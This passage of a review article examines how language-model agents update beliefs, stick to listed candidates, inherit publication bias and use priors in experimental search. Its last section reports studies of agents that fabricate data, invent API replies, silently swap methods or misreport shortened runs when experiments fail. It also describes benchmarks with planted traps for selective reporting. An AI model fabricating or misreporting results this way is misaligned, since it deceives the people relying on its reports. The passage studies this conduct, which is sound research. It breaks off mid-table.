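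The comparison was exploratory, however. The only comparison planned in advance was between the full system and random edits, and the full system had no advantage in ranking there either (−0.008, with an interval from −0.034 to +0.018). The model's edits improved the ranking when a fixed rule chose the measurements at random, but Zeng and Luo didn't test whether a single recommendation would have worked as well in that setting. Their result also concerns only whether the language model needs to keep seeing new data, since the predictor learned from every measurement in both versions.

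### How far should a belief move?

Economists have a way to tell whether someone responds too much or too little to evidence without knowing the right answer. Suppose the catalyst agent gives a probability of 0.5 that the best catalyst is platinum. One result raises this to 0.9, and the next lowers it to 0.6. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes:

0.4² + (−0.3)² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25

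The uncertainty of a yes-or-no belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which fell only from 0.25 to 0.24, even though the agent changed its mind a great deal. Subtracting this fall of 0.01 from the total movement of 0.25 gives an excess movement of 0.24.

A Bayesian, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, has an average excess movement of zero. The reason is that a Bayesian's belief now, *b*, must equal the average of the beliefs it may hold after the next result, *b*′. If it expected to become more confident in platinum, it would already have grounds to be more confident. This is called the martingale property, and it gives

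E[(*b*′ − *b*)²] = E[*b*′²] − *b*² = *b*(1 − *b*) − E[*b*′(1 − *b*′)]

where E means the average over possible results. The left side is the expected movement and the right side the expected fall in uncertainty. As Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain, the equality holds whatever process produces the evidence.

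A single case can't show that an agent overreacts, because a Bayesian can also get an unlucky result. Suppose a Bayesian assigns platinum a probability of 0.9, and the next result has a 25% chance of lowering this to 0.6 and a 75% chance of raising it to 1. The expected movement (the average squared change in probability) is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, also a drop of 0.03. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is evidence of overreaction only if such swings happen too often across many cases.

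The Martingale score, from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, uses the same property. It is the slope β₁ in a regression of belief changes on the beliefs before them:

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + error

For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that the agent tends to become more confident in options it already favours, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means that strong beliefs tend to fall and weak ones tend to rise, a sign of overreaction to new evidence. For example, if the slope is −0.2, the expected change in a belief of 0.8 is 0.1 lower than in a belief of 0.3.

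He et al. found entrenchment in many models that were forecasting events, judging papers or arguing about contested opinions. They compared each model's belief at the start of an answer with its belief at the end, after reasoning. Unlike these tasks, an experiment keeps producing new measurements, so the same models might do the opposite there.

### Overreaction in seven search problems

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to agents that search for good experiments. Its seven datasets covered two chemical reactions, two proteins, short peptides that clump together, molecules for solar cells, and mixtures of metals that act as catalysts. They ranged in size from 301 to 159,129 candidates. In each of ten rounds, the agent chose a batch of 3 to 10 candidates and received their measured results from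 a table.

The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each received three kinds of prompt. The default prompt named the chemicals and described the task. The alias prompt kept chemical properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The blind prompt removed all the chemistry and presented the task as optimising an unknown function of options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The measurements behind the labels stayed the same, so any difference in results between prompts came from prior knowledge or assumptions about the chemistry.

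Knowing the chemistry helped by about one batch of experiments on average compared with the blind prompt, but the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, and for some datasets the names made the results worse. Models that reasoned before answering scored about 0.7 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method for each dataset scores 1. They beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides, but no set-up beat it on average across the datasets.

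Akke and colleagues measured beliefs by having a separate model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimate how likely the agent thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. For a chemical reaction, this produced one set of probabilities for the ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), another for the solvents, and so on. They also inferred beliefs from the choices alone, by counting how often each option appeared in a batch. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. Their formula for movement adds up the changes for every option, so counting "platinum" and "not platinum" separately in the earlier example would double all three figures.

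Errors by the judge model would make even a perfect Bayesian seem to overreact. If the judge reads a belief of 0.7 as 0.9 and reads the next one correctly, the belief appears to start high and then fall. With a judging error of variance σ² and true beliefs of variance Var(β), a Bayesian's apparent slope is

−σ² / (Var(β) + σ²)

With standard deviations of 0.1 for the error and 0.2 for the beliefs, this gives −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. The original Martingale score has no correction for this. Akke and colleagues replaced the belief just before the change with the one from a round earlier, whose judging error is separate, and calculated

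Cov(Δ*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. In a test with a simulated Bayesian and added noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, close enough to zero to be chance.

For excess movement, they estimated the noise from how often a change reversed the previous one, then subtracted it. This correction is cautious because real overreaction also produces reversals. In the platinum example, the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 looks the same as the correction of a misread 0.9, so the method would remove the whole excess.

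After these corrections, beliefs still moved too much and the slope remained negative for every prompt type and in every round. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data rather than cling to their priors.

The evidence against entrenchment is strong, but the amount of overreaction is less certain. The judge reported overconfident beliefs, and it is unclear from the study how much of that overconfidence came from the judge itself. If the judge reported mild preferences as near-certainties, it would also have exaggerated every change of mind. Beliefs inferred from the agents' choices showed the same overreaction, but an agent that searches sensibly may test platinum in one batch and nickel in the next without changing its beliefs much.

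### Staying close to the list

The agents reacted strongly to data but did not explore widely. Akke and colleagues counted how many components differed between each proposal and the most similar candidate already tested. For a reaction with a choice of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature, changing only the solvent gives a distance of one out of five. Models that reasoned stayed closer to tested candidates than every statistical method except one that changes a single component of the best candidate so far. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness because the models' choices cluster around the candidates listed in their prompts.

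They also estimated how the models weighed a candidate's predicted value μ against its uncertainty σ, both taken from a Gaussian process and put on a standard scale:

P(choose *x*) ∝ exp(*V*μ(*x*) + *U*σ(*x*))

A positive *U* means that the chooser prefers uncertain candidates, as Bayesian optimisation often does. For the models that reasoned, *U* was about −3, so they were about one twentieth (e⁻³) as likely to choose a candidate that was one standard deviation more uncertain than another with the same predicted value. This evidence partly overlaps with the distance measure, because a Gaussian process is most uncertain far from the tested candidates.

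Yet 92% of the reasoning traces contained at least one exploratory hypothesis. We would expect about that many by chance. A trace contained about seven hypotheses, and about 40% of all hypotheses were exploratory, so if they were spread at random, 1 − 0.6⁷ = 97% of traces would have at least one. The better evidence that the models acted on their exploratory ideas is that 94% of the exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one option that the model then chose.

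Still, when traces expressed a stronger intention to explore, the models' choices were no more distant or rare, and they covered only slightly more new options. A model can try something new while staying close to its list. In the catalyst search, an agent might say it will explore molybdenum nitride and then test it at 600 kelvin because platinum did well there. The agent has then tried a new catalyst without learning how it performs at higher temperatures, where it works best.

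Telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not significantly change distance, rarity or coverage, although Akke and colleagues tried only one such instruction. A statistical tool that ranked candidates by value and uncertainty worked better, moving *U* about halfway towards its value for the uncertainty-seeking methods.

### Taking the history out of the prompt

To test whether the list of tested candidates causes the stickiness, Akke and colleagues deleted the list from the agent's prompt but kept all the data in the statistical tool. The agent could still learn from past results through the tool's rankings, and it still made the final selection. They also removed the tool's options for including or excluding particular components, because an agent with no record of its earlier choices kept applying the same filters.

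Without the history, agents chose much more uncertain candidates, with values of *U* similar to those of Thompson sampling, a standard method that mixes exploration and exploitation. Their choices also better matched their stated intention to explore. In a further test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Akke and colleagues removed the history and the filters separately. Removing the history led the agents to choose candidates farther from those already tested, so the prompt's list of past experiments was a cause of the stickiness. Removing the filters had almost no effect.

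It was probably not the only cause. With the default prompt, the distance measure rose only from about −0.30 to −0.25, on a scale where random choice scores 0. Agents without a history also had little to rely on except the tool, so their choices may have looked more exploratory because more of them came from the tool.

More exploration did not measurably improve the results either. The 95% interval for the change in performance was −0.06 to +0.02 with the default prompt and −0.02 to +0.05 with the blind one. These intervals do not show that the history "keeps LLM decision-making suboptimal", as Akke and colleagues write. Staying near good candidates may even help when the best candidates are close together.

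An agent may also stick to its list because it can't generate anything better to test. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. The models could measure the same variant again, which is useful when a high reading may be luck. On a generated test problem, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. Two simple scripted strategies, which chose better variants than any of the models, used 24% and 38%.

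Most new variants the models named did not work, and the simulated laboratory rejected them. Karim and Keon took the three models that repeated variants the most and gave them a tidy summary of their past readings, then a description of how the problem was built. Neither changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points, but a list of untried variants reduced it in all three. These models seem to have repeated variants largely because they ran out of plausible new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem, in that it often picked a final variant it had measured only once. Context-stickiness may therefore be partly a pull towards what the prompt lists and partly difficulty naming anything else. Models also clearly differ in how much they return to old candidates.

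### Could stickiness explain the shuffling result?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents are insensitive to feedback, but Akke and colleagues suggest that agents may instead be responding to the names of the tested genes, which stay in the prompt when the outcomes are shuffled. For example, an agent that has tested ten genes from one immune pathway might propose more genes from that pathway because those names are in its prompt. It would then make similar proposals whichever of the ten were labelled hits, and find about as many hits as it would without shuffling.

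The idea is reasonable, but Akke and colleagues did not repeat the shuffling, and stickiness alone does not make shuffling harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two stickiest models in their study, yet it found 37% fewer hits when Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the outcomes. A model can stay close to its list and still prefer the neighbours of successful genes, so false labels would lead it to the wrong neighbours. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open models, a simpler explanation is that they made poor use of outcomes. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to shuffle the outcomes for those models and record both which genes they propose next and how many hits they find.

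### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | What the agent still sees | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the outcomes | Tested options with wrong outcomes | True outcomes lead to better finds than false ones |
| Hiding the outcomes | At most, the tested options without outcomes | Outcomes add something to prior knowledge |
| Reassigning scores before one decision | Tested options with each other's scores | The next choice depends on which option got which score |
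| Removing the history | The task, and any tool that holds the data | The record in the prompt affects the choice |

An agent may find fewer hits when outcomes are shuffled because it lacks useful information or because the false outcomes mislead it. Adding a condition in which the agent sees no outcomes separates these two effects. In Wainrib and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 8.9 more hits with true outcomes than with none, and 2.0 fewer with false outcomes than with none, so most of the difference between true and false outcomes came from useful information.

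If shuffling or hiding the outcomes doesn't change the number of hits, the agent may still be responding to them in ways that don't help. Reassigning scores can reveal such a response, but not whether it is a good one. Removing the history removes both the options and their outcomes, so it can't show whether the agent was favouring listed options or reacting to their results. Akke and colleagues' agents could still get information about past results from the tool, so the list is the more likely cause in their case.

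None of these tests measures how much an agent could have learned. Measuring that requires comparing the agent with a method that uses the same outcomes well. Edwards and colleagues trained a program on 1,349 earlier gene screens to use outcomes to make better choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in the first rounds and then levelled off, while the program started lower and kept improving. In one screen, giving the program the outcomes of the first three rounds raised its hits in the fourth from 7 to 11. Over whole runs, the program and Gemini scored about the same (4.83 and 4.71). When the program took over from Gemini after three rounds, the score rose to 5.67. The later outcomes therefore contained useful information that Gemini alone was not using.

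## How does the published record tilt an agent's choices?

Until its first result comes in, an agent can rely only on what its model learned from text, much of which derives from published papers. Papers mention some options thousands of times and others hardly at all, and they report successes more readily than failures. Some also contain the tables that researchers later use to test agents. As a result, an agent can pass over the best option for a much-cited one, or pick the best option immediately because its model memorised the table.

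### Well-known names

In one search problem from Akke and colleagues' biochemical study, the agent had 12 ligands to choose from for a reaction in which palladium joins two ring-shaped molecules. The best was CgMe-PPh, but the best-known ligand for this class of reactions is XPhos. A Google Scholar search for XPhos with palladium returns 2,600 hits, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh. XPhos appears 435 times in RedPajama and C4, two large public collections of training text, while CgMe-PPh does not appear in either.

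Random choice would select each ligand 8.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh 5.6% of the time when it saw the real names and 48.5% under the blind prompt, which hid all the chemistry. It chose XPhos 63.3% of the time with names and 12.3% without. Qwen3.5 chose CgMe-PPh 12.7% of the time with names and 33.9% without. Akke and colleagues write that both models consistently avoided CgMe-PPh. That is a fair description of GPT-5.4, but Qwen3.5 still chose it more often than chance with the names visible. The other three models showed no significant difference.

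GPT-5.4 mentioned XPhos in its reasoning in 96.7% of rounds, but mentioned CgMe-PPh, the better ligand, in only 22.7%. In a fifth of its campaigns, it never mentioned CgMe-PPh. When it did, it often described the ligand as a possible high-value target for exploration, but then usually chose something else.

The alias prompt, which hid the names but kept the chemical descriptions, helps show how much of this comes from names. For GPT-5.4, the share of CgMe-PPh rose from 5.6% to 22.3% under the alias prompt, and to 48.5% when the descriptions were hidden too. Names therefore account for at most 17 points of the 43-point rise, and perhaps fewer, since the alias prompt also leaves out the exact reaction. The rest probably comes from textbook chemistry. The descriptions present XPhos as very bulky and electron-rich, which chemists often want in a ligand for palladium, and CgMe-PPh as only moderately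 bulky.

Naming the protein had a similar but smaller effect. TrpB is an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan, and the task was to choose amino acids for four positions in it. When the prompt identified the enzyme, the five models together put tryptophan in 6.5% of the positions in the first round, against 4.8% when it didn't. Phenylalanine, which also has a ring-shaped side chain, rose from 5.0% to 6.0%. The models often gave the plausible reason that these rings would stack against the ring in the enzyme's raw material, but tryptophan fills only 0.2% of the positions in the best 1% of variants, where an even spread would give 5%. Over the whole campaign the excess of tryptophan was no longer significant, so the experimental results seem to have partly corrected the models' initial bias.

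Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, turned the alias comparison into a general check. The user replaces each name with a code, shuffles the rows, and gives the coded and uncoded tables to a model in separate sessions. Cuccarese asked Claude to rank 100 genes as drug targets for each of four cancers, using only the numbers in the table. On average, 16% of the top 20 changed when codes replaced the names. In colorectal cancer, the famous cancer gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. With the name visible, the model also cited drugs that the table didn't mention. In a brain cancer, the obscure gene DPP8 had the strongest signal of its kind in the data, but it ranked ninth under its own name and third under a code.

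Each of these comparisons rests on one pair of rankings, and two runs of an identical prompt would probably also differ a little. Replacing names with codes doesn't always hide a gene's identity, since a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal tumours is recognisably KRAS. The coded ranking also isn't necessarily better, because the existence of drugs against KRAS is a good reason to rank it highly. Both rankings put all 11 approved drug targets in the top 20, so those targets can't be used to choose between them.

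Language models also favor familiar options outside chemistry and biology. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured this bias in 22 models with multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia to score each option's popularity. The bias was strongest in a version of the test designed as a "popular trap".

Bias is harder to tell from knowledge when nobody has compared the choices with the right answers. Edwards and colleagues found that models from different companies selected similar genes for their screens, with many from RNA and protein metabolism and few from developmental biology. This could be a shared bias, or it could be sound judgement if RNA and protein metabolism genes affect more of the outcomes that biologists measure.

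### Published successes and unpublished failures

Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true. Their tests have a power of 0.8, so they detect 80% of true effects, and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The 20 true ideas give 16 positive results and the 80 false ones give 4, for a total of 20. If the researchers publish every positive result but only a fifth of the 80 null results, the literature contains 20 + 16 = 36 tests. About 56% of these published tests are positive, compared with 20% of all the tests.

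The published positives are as reliable as before, since 16 of the 20 are still true. The distortion is in how often ideas appear to work. About 17 of the 36 published ideas are true, or 47%, so an agent that took the literature at face value would start from 47% instead of 20%. This matters most after a failure. If *p* is the probability that an idea is true before the test, then after one null result it is

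P(true | null) = 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*))

which is 5% for *p* = 0.20 and 16% for *p* = 0.47. The misled agent would be three times as confident in an idea that had just failed, and could waste more runs on it.

Real literatures can be more lopsided than this. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. If both groups tested equally promising ideas, a positive result was about 30 times as likely as a null one to reach an ordinary journal, because (96/4)/(44/56) ≈ 30. This calculation is probably too simple, since some researchers rework an analysis until the result is positive, and Registered Reports may attract riskier ideas.

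Computational research has the problem too. Lee reports that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on machine learning for fluid equations and found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods. They found that 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods. An agent that learned from these articles would have good reason, going by their text, to try machine learning first.

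Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the distortion as a "null result gap", the share of a field's hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% as successful and uses a large replication project's figure of 36% for the share that hold up, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three are rough, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false.

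Chauhan then argues that research agents widen the gap when they search the literature, when they summarise it, and when an automated reviewer scores their work. Multiplying a factor for each stage (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), all assumed rather than measured, gives an "amplification index" of 2.18. The definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index could not show a reduction in bias even for an agent that searched for failed replications and gave them full weight.

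In the first of the three stages, abstracts that support a hypothesis tend to share its wording, so a search for the hypothesis finds them first. In Chauhan's example, an agent looking for ways to improve self-control could find many older papers on ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs out with use, and miss the large replication that found little support for it.

It is still unclear whether published successes make models overestimate the odds of success. Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was public when each trial began, but has not run the test. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports related figures for recent models that proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Changes meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time for Fable 5.1, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi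 K3. Failures missing from the training texts may have contributed to the unsuccessful proposals, but so could many other things, such as a poor understanding of the program.

### Missing null hypotheses

Models trained on text that seldom reports null results may also seldom propose null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and asked for hypotheses. 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated ideas that the models had derived from their work. The abstract states that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, but the main text says that scientists proposed them infrequently and every model did so even less often. Systems that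 searched the web also proposed few.

In the catalyst search, a null hypothesis might be that palladium and platinum perform equally well at every temperature. An agent that proposed this hypothesis could compare the two metals at two or three temperatures and, if they matched, use the remaining palladium runs for something else.

Bao and colleagues blame the shortage on unpublished null results. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by varying the models' training data. Their comparison also favours the scientists, whose hypotheses came from finished papers. An author who already knows that an effect is absent has a good reason to hypothesise its absence. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

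Language models could worsen the shortage of null results in their own training data. In 39 million papers on medicine and social science, Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with at least one null claim had been rising, then fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT. If language models caused the drop, later models will train on even fewer null results. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other changes in publishing since 2022 could also be responsible.

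In the same study, however, reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses for a given paper and differed more from one another than models without reasoning, whose hypotheses were very similar.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 frontier models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses. They gave each model the full text of 102 papers and asked for hypotheses that would extend the work. For the materials papers, ideas from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, versus 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Drawing ten ideas from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas from 2.9 to only 3.6. A researcher who consults several models may therefore get less independent advice than it seems.

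A difference between the two tasks could explain much of this. Bisht and colleagues' models all had the same full paper to build on, whereas Bao and colleagues' models received only the background and the puzzle. Bisht and colleagues also compared models only with other models, and ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might produce similar ideas too.

### Does hotter mean purer?

A model can pick up general rules from published recipes, as well as favourite names. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* with 240 syntheses of their own. They tried to make each of eight oxides under the same 30 firing conditions and measured the product's purity. They then showed GPT-5.6-Sol two recipes for the same oxide and asked which would give the purer result. Guessing would be right half the time. In some versions they hid the target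 and its starting materials, and in others the temperatures.

| Information in the prompt | All eight oxides | Six oxides that do better with heat | One oxide that does worse with heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| No chemistry | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| No temperatures | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

For the six oxides that do better with heat, hiding the chemistry lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02. Van Tilborg and colleagues report a drop from 0.74 to 0.72 in their conclusion, but their results for the individual oxides average 0.76 and 0.74. The model seems to have judged these recipes mainly by heat, choosing the hotter one in 72% of the pairs that differed in peak temperature.

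It did use some chemistry, however. When the chemistry was hidden, it chose the hotter recipe 88% of the time, and its accuracy on the oxide that does worse with heat fell from 0.62 to 0.25. Knowing the target had evidently helped it avoid applying the "hotter is better" rule where the rule fails. Accuracy fell only slightly on the other six, which mostly shows that chemical knowledge adds little when the rule already gives the right answer.

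This prior was a valuable starting point. Van Tilborg and colleagues replayed the experiments as a search that tried three recipes per round. Before any measurement, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the true purities, compared with −0.13 for a Gaussian process, which had no data yet and opened with a fixed, varied selection. The Gaussian process caught up by the second round, and from the third it had found more of the best recipes than the model.

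A crude rule that put the hottest recipes first, with longer firing as a tie-breaker, found good recipes even sooner than the model. Over the whole search, the two ordered the recipes about equally well, scoring 0.72 for the rule and 0.74 for the model (random order scores about 0.5). The model's advantage was on the oxide that does worse with heat, where the rule failed badly, scoring 0.22, and the model still scored 0.67.

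### Test data the model has already seen

A prior can also look better than it is because the model has already seen the test in training. Akke and colleagues originally included an eighth dataset, with 192 combinations of ingredients for perovskites, a family of crystals. When the prompt used the real names, all the models consistently put one of the three best candidates in their first batch of three, which a random batch would do about 5% of the time. With aliases, the models lost this ability, and the researchers left the dataset out of their main results.

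An agent that remembers the answer can score well without planning, so its score is weak evidence of how it would search among new materials. Replacing names with aliases can expose this, but it also hides the ordinary knowledge a model attaches to those names, so it can't fully separate that knowledge from a memorised table. Unpublished materials are a cleaner test. Three of the oxides in van Tilborg and colleagues' experiment had never appeared in any report, and the researchers have kept those oxides' identities secret so that future models can't learn them either.

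GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78% of comparisons for the four known oxides and 62% for the three new ones. (The eighth has a known and an unknown form that are hard to tell apart.) When the prompt left out the chemistry, the gap widened, to 75% against 53%. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation, that the model had memorised recipes for the known oxides. It could hardly recall the recipe for a material it couldn't identify, so leaving out the chemistry should have closed the gap.

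The effect of temperature explains the gap better. Purity rose with temperature for all four known oxides, with an average correlation of 0.68, but the average correlation for the new ones was 0.02. With so few materials, this difference could be chance. It could also be an indirect effect of publication, if chemists are more likely to have already made the materials that form under ordinary hot firing. Tests on published materials would then overstate the ability of a model that had learned the usual rule that hotter firing gives purer products, even if it had memorised none of the answers.

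### Training on failures

When the literature lacks failed experiments, developers can try to add them to the training data. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on both unsuccessful and successful reactions. In a controlled dataset, the method worked with as few as 20 successful reactions if there were at least 40 times as many failures, or about 800.

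The benefit of failure data seems to depend on how scarce successes are. With 22 successes, Bisht and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.6% with failure data and 54.9% without it. With 220 successes, accuracy was higher without it. Failure data would therefore help most with little-studied reactions, where an agent's prior is also weakest. But a search of 20 runs can't produce 800 failures, so most would have to come from other laboratories' unpublished records.

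Predicting a reaction also differs from choosing an experiment. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Raccuglia and colleagues that comes closer to testing that choice. A machine-learning program trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. The program was not a language-model agent, but the result suggests that laboratory notebooks hold useful information that papers leave out.

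Putting failures in the prompt takes less compute than retraining the model, but it may not shift a strong prior. In one version of the oxide search, van Tilborg and colleagues showed the model the three best and two worst recipes found so far. The average ordering score rose from 0.74 to 0.78, and seven of the eight oxides improved. The score rose by only 0.004 for the oxide that does worse with heat, where the model most needed correcting.

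The cause of each failure matters as well. Lee distinguishes experiments that failed because the method was flawed from sound experiments that found no effect, and puts cases where nobody can tell in a third group. If a laboratory's molybdenum nitride run failed because the reactor leaked, and the laboratory recorded only "no yield", a model trained on that record would learn to avoid molybdenum nitride even though it is the best catalyst.

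## What does an agent report when the experiment cannot be run as planned?

An agent's own experiments also fail, for example when a simulation crashes, a download breaks off, or training would take longer than the budget allows. The agent can report the problem, or it can run an easier experiment or make up the result and then claim to have carried out the original plan. This second response is silent substitution, and how often it happens depends heavily on the model and on whether its instructions allow it to stop.

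### From a failed run to a finished report

Suppose the catalyst agent planned to simulate 60 seconds of reaction for each combination, but the run for molybdenum nitride at 700 kelvin keeps crashing, even when the agent shortens it to 6 seconds. The agent then extends a straight line through the yields at 500 and 600 kelvin, 20% and 32%, and enters the resulting 44% in the results file as the yield at 700 kelvin. Its report describes 20 simulations of 60 seconds each. The true yield is 80%, but the report ranks platinum first with 61%, and a reader can't tell that the simulation of the best combination never finished. If the agent had labelled the 44% as an estimate, the reader could at least have discounted it.

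*PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, describes the same sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into an error or a very slow calculation. It then fills the output files using simplified formulas, fixed numbers or hand-fitted curves instead of looking for the cause of the problem. The files have the right format, so the made-up data are hard to spot from the files alone. In one task on quantum materials, the agent's program looked complete, but the data for several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

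Agents can also replace part of the method. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning work. In one, the agent couldn't get a text-generating component to run, so it substituted a lookup of exactly matching text, which reached the expected scores without any training. In another, the download of a pretrained model failed and the agent trained from scratch, which made the comparison with the original meaningless. Agents replaced a core part of the method in five runs and changed the set-up without saying so in six. The paper also counts 16 runs that stopped early although the agent claimed a full test, but many of these hit a memory or time limit, so the count may overstate how often agents hid a shortened test.

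Agents sometimes switch to an easier experiment before anything has failed. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched to an easier version of the experiment before it had written any code. It reported the number from the easier version and never measured the version that the task specified.

### Tasks with missing data

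Researchers can measure how often agents do this by setting tasks where the right answer is that the work can't be done. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 such tasks for *SciIntegrity-Bench*, three for each of eleven kinds of misconduct, and ran seven models on every task. The agent could run code, read and write files, submit finished work, or quit with an explanation. They then checked each report and trace against a list of violations they had written beforehand.

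They found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6%. Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct, so it isn't a rate of fabrication. Kimi 2.5 Pro was responsible for 12 of the 36 cases, GPT-5.2 for two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one. The kind of task mattered just as much:

| What the task tempted the agent to do | Misconduct | Misconduct or poor method |
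|---|---|---|
| Break a stated constraint, such as which tool to use | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Invent missing data | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| Invent missing steps in a procedure | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Present a correlation as a cause | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| Simplify the specified method | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Tune on the test data | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers only 21 runs. The low rate for simplifying a method may not be reassuring, because at least two of those three tasks only required the agent to apply a given formula to a file it had. Yang and colleagues describe all 33 tasks as impossible to complete honestly, but these seem possible. Agents mostly did the work when they could, and problems arose when something they needed was missing.

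In one task, for example, the agent had to send interview texts to a particular commercial model but had no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake reply from that model, including a message number and usage statistics, and based its report on the fake reply. In another task, the agent had to analyse sensor readings, but the file contained only nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

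According to the abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing, but in the detailed results of repeated runs, only six did. GPT-5.2 generated none in nine runs, although the main results include one case of misconduct by this model in the same category. The other six generated data in every run for the empty sensor file and for a set of ocean measurements with most values missing. No model generated synthetic data when asked for a yearly electricity forecast from one week of real data, which allowed at least some analysis.

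These results come from a prompt that strongly discouraged honesty about failure. It forbade the agent to stop because of "errors, missing data, or uncertainty", and the description of the quit tool called quitting "project failure". Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the missing-data tasks without the instructions to keep going:

| Result in 63 runs | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
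| Generated synthetic data | 36 | 35 |
| Generated it without saying so | 13 | 2 |

The instructions strongly affected disclosure but had almost no effect on whether agents generated data. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence of a built-in preference for completing tasks. That may be right, but the milder prompt still seems to have required a full report with figures, and they don't list the "project failure" wording among the text they removed. The test therefore doesn't show what agents do when they are free to stop. Agents also often disclosed a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged, so disclosure didn't always help the reader.

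### Planted traps in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The AI Scientist v2 is a successor to the system that had reported a worse result as a "3.3% improvement". They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and planted four traps in it.

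To test how each system chose benchmarks, the researchers had it pick four of 20 datasets with meaningless names. The prompt gave the best known score for each dataset, and easier datasets had higher scores. To detect leakage from the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even the correct rule could score only 80% or 70%. To test the choice of metric, they defined two equally good measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. To test for selective reporting, they gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores but not the training or validation scores. A sound selection step would ignore the test scores and keep choosing the same experiment.

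| Trap | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Not found, but it took the first four listed in 82.4% of runs | Found: 47.1% of choices were from the easiest of five levels, against 18.0% with no scores listed |
| Leakage from test data | Not found | Not found |
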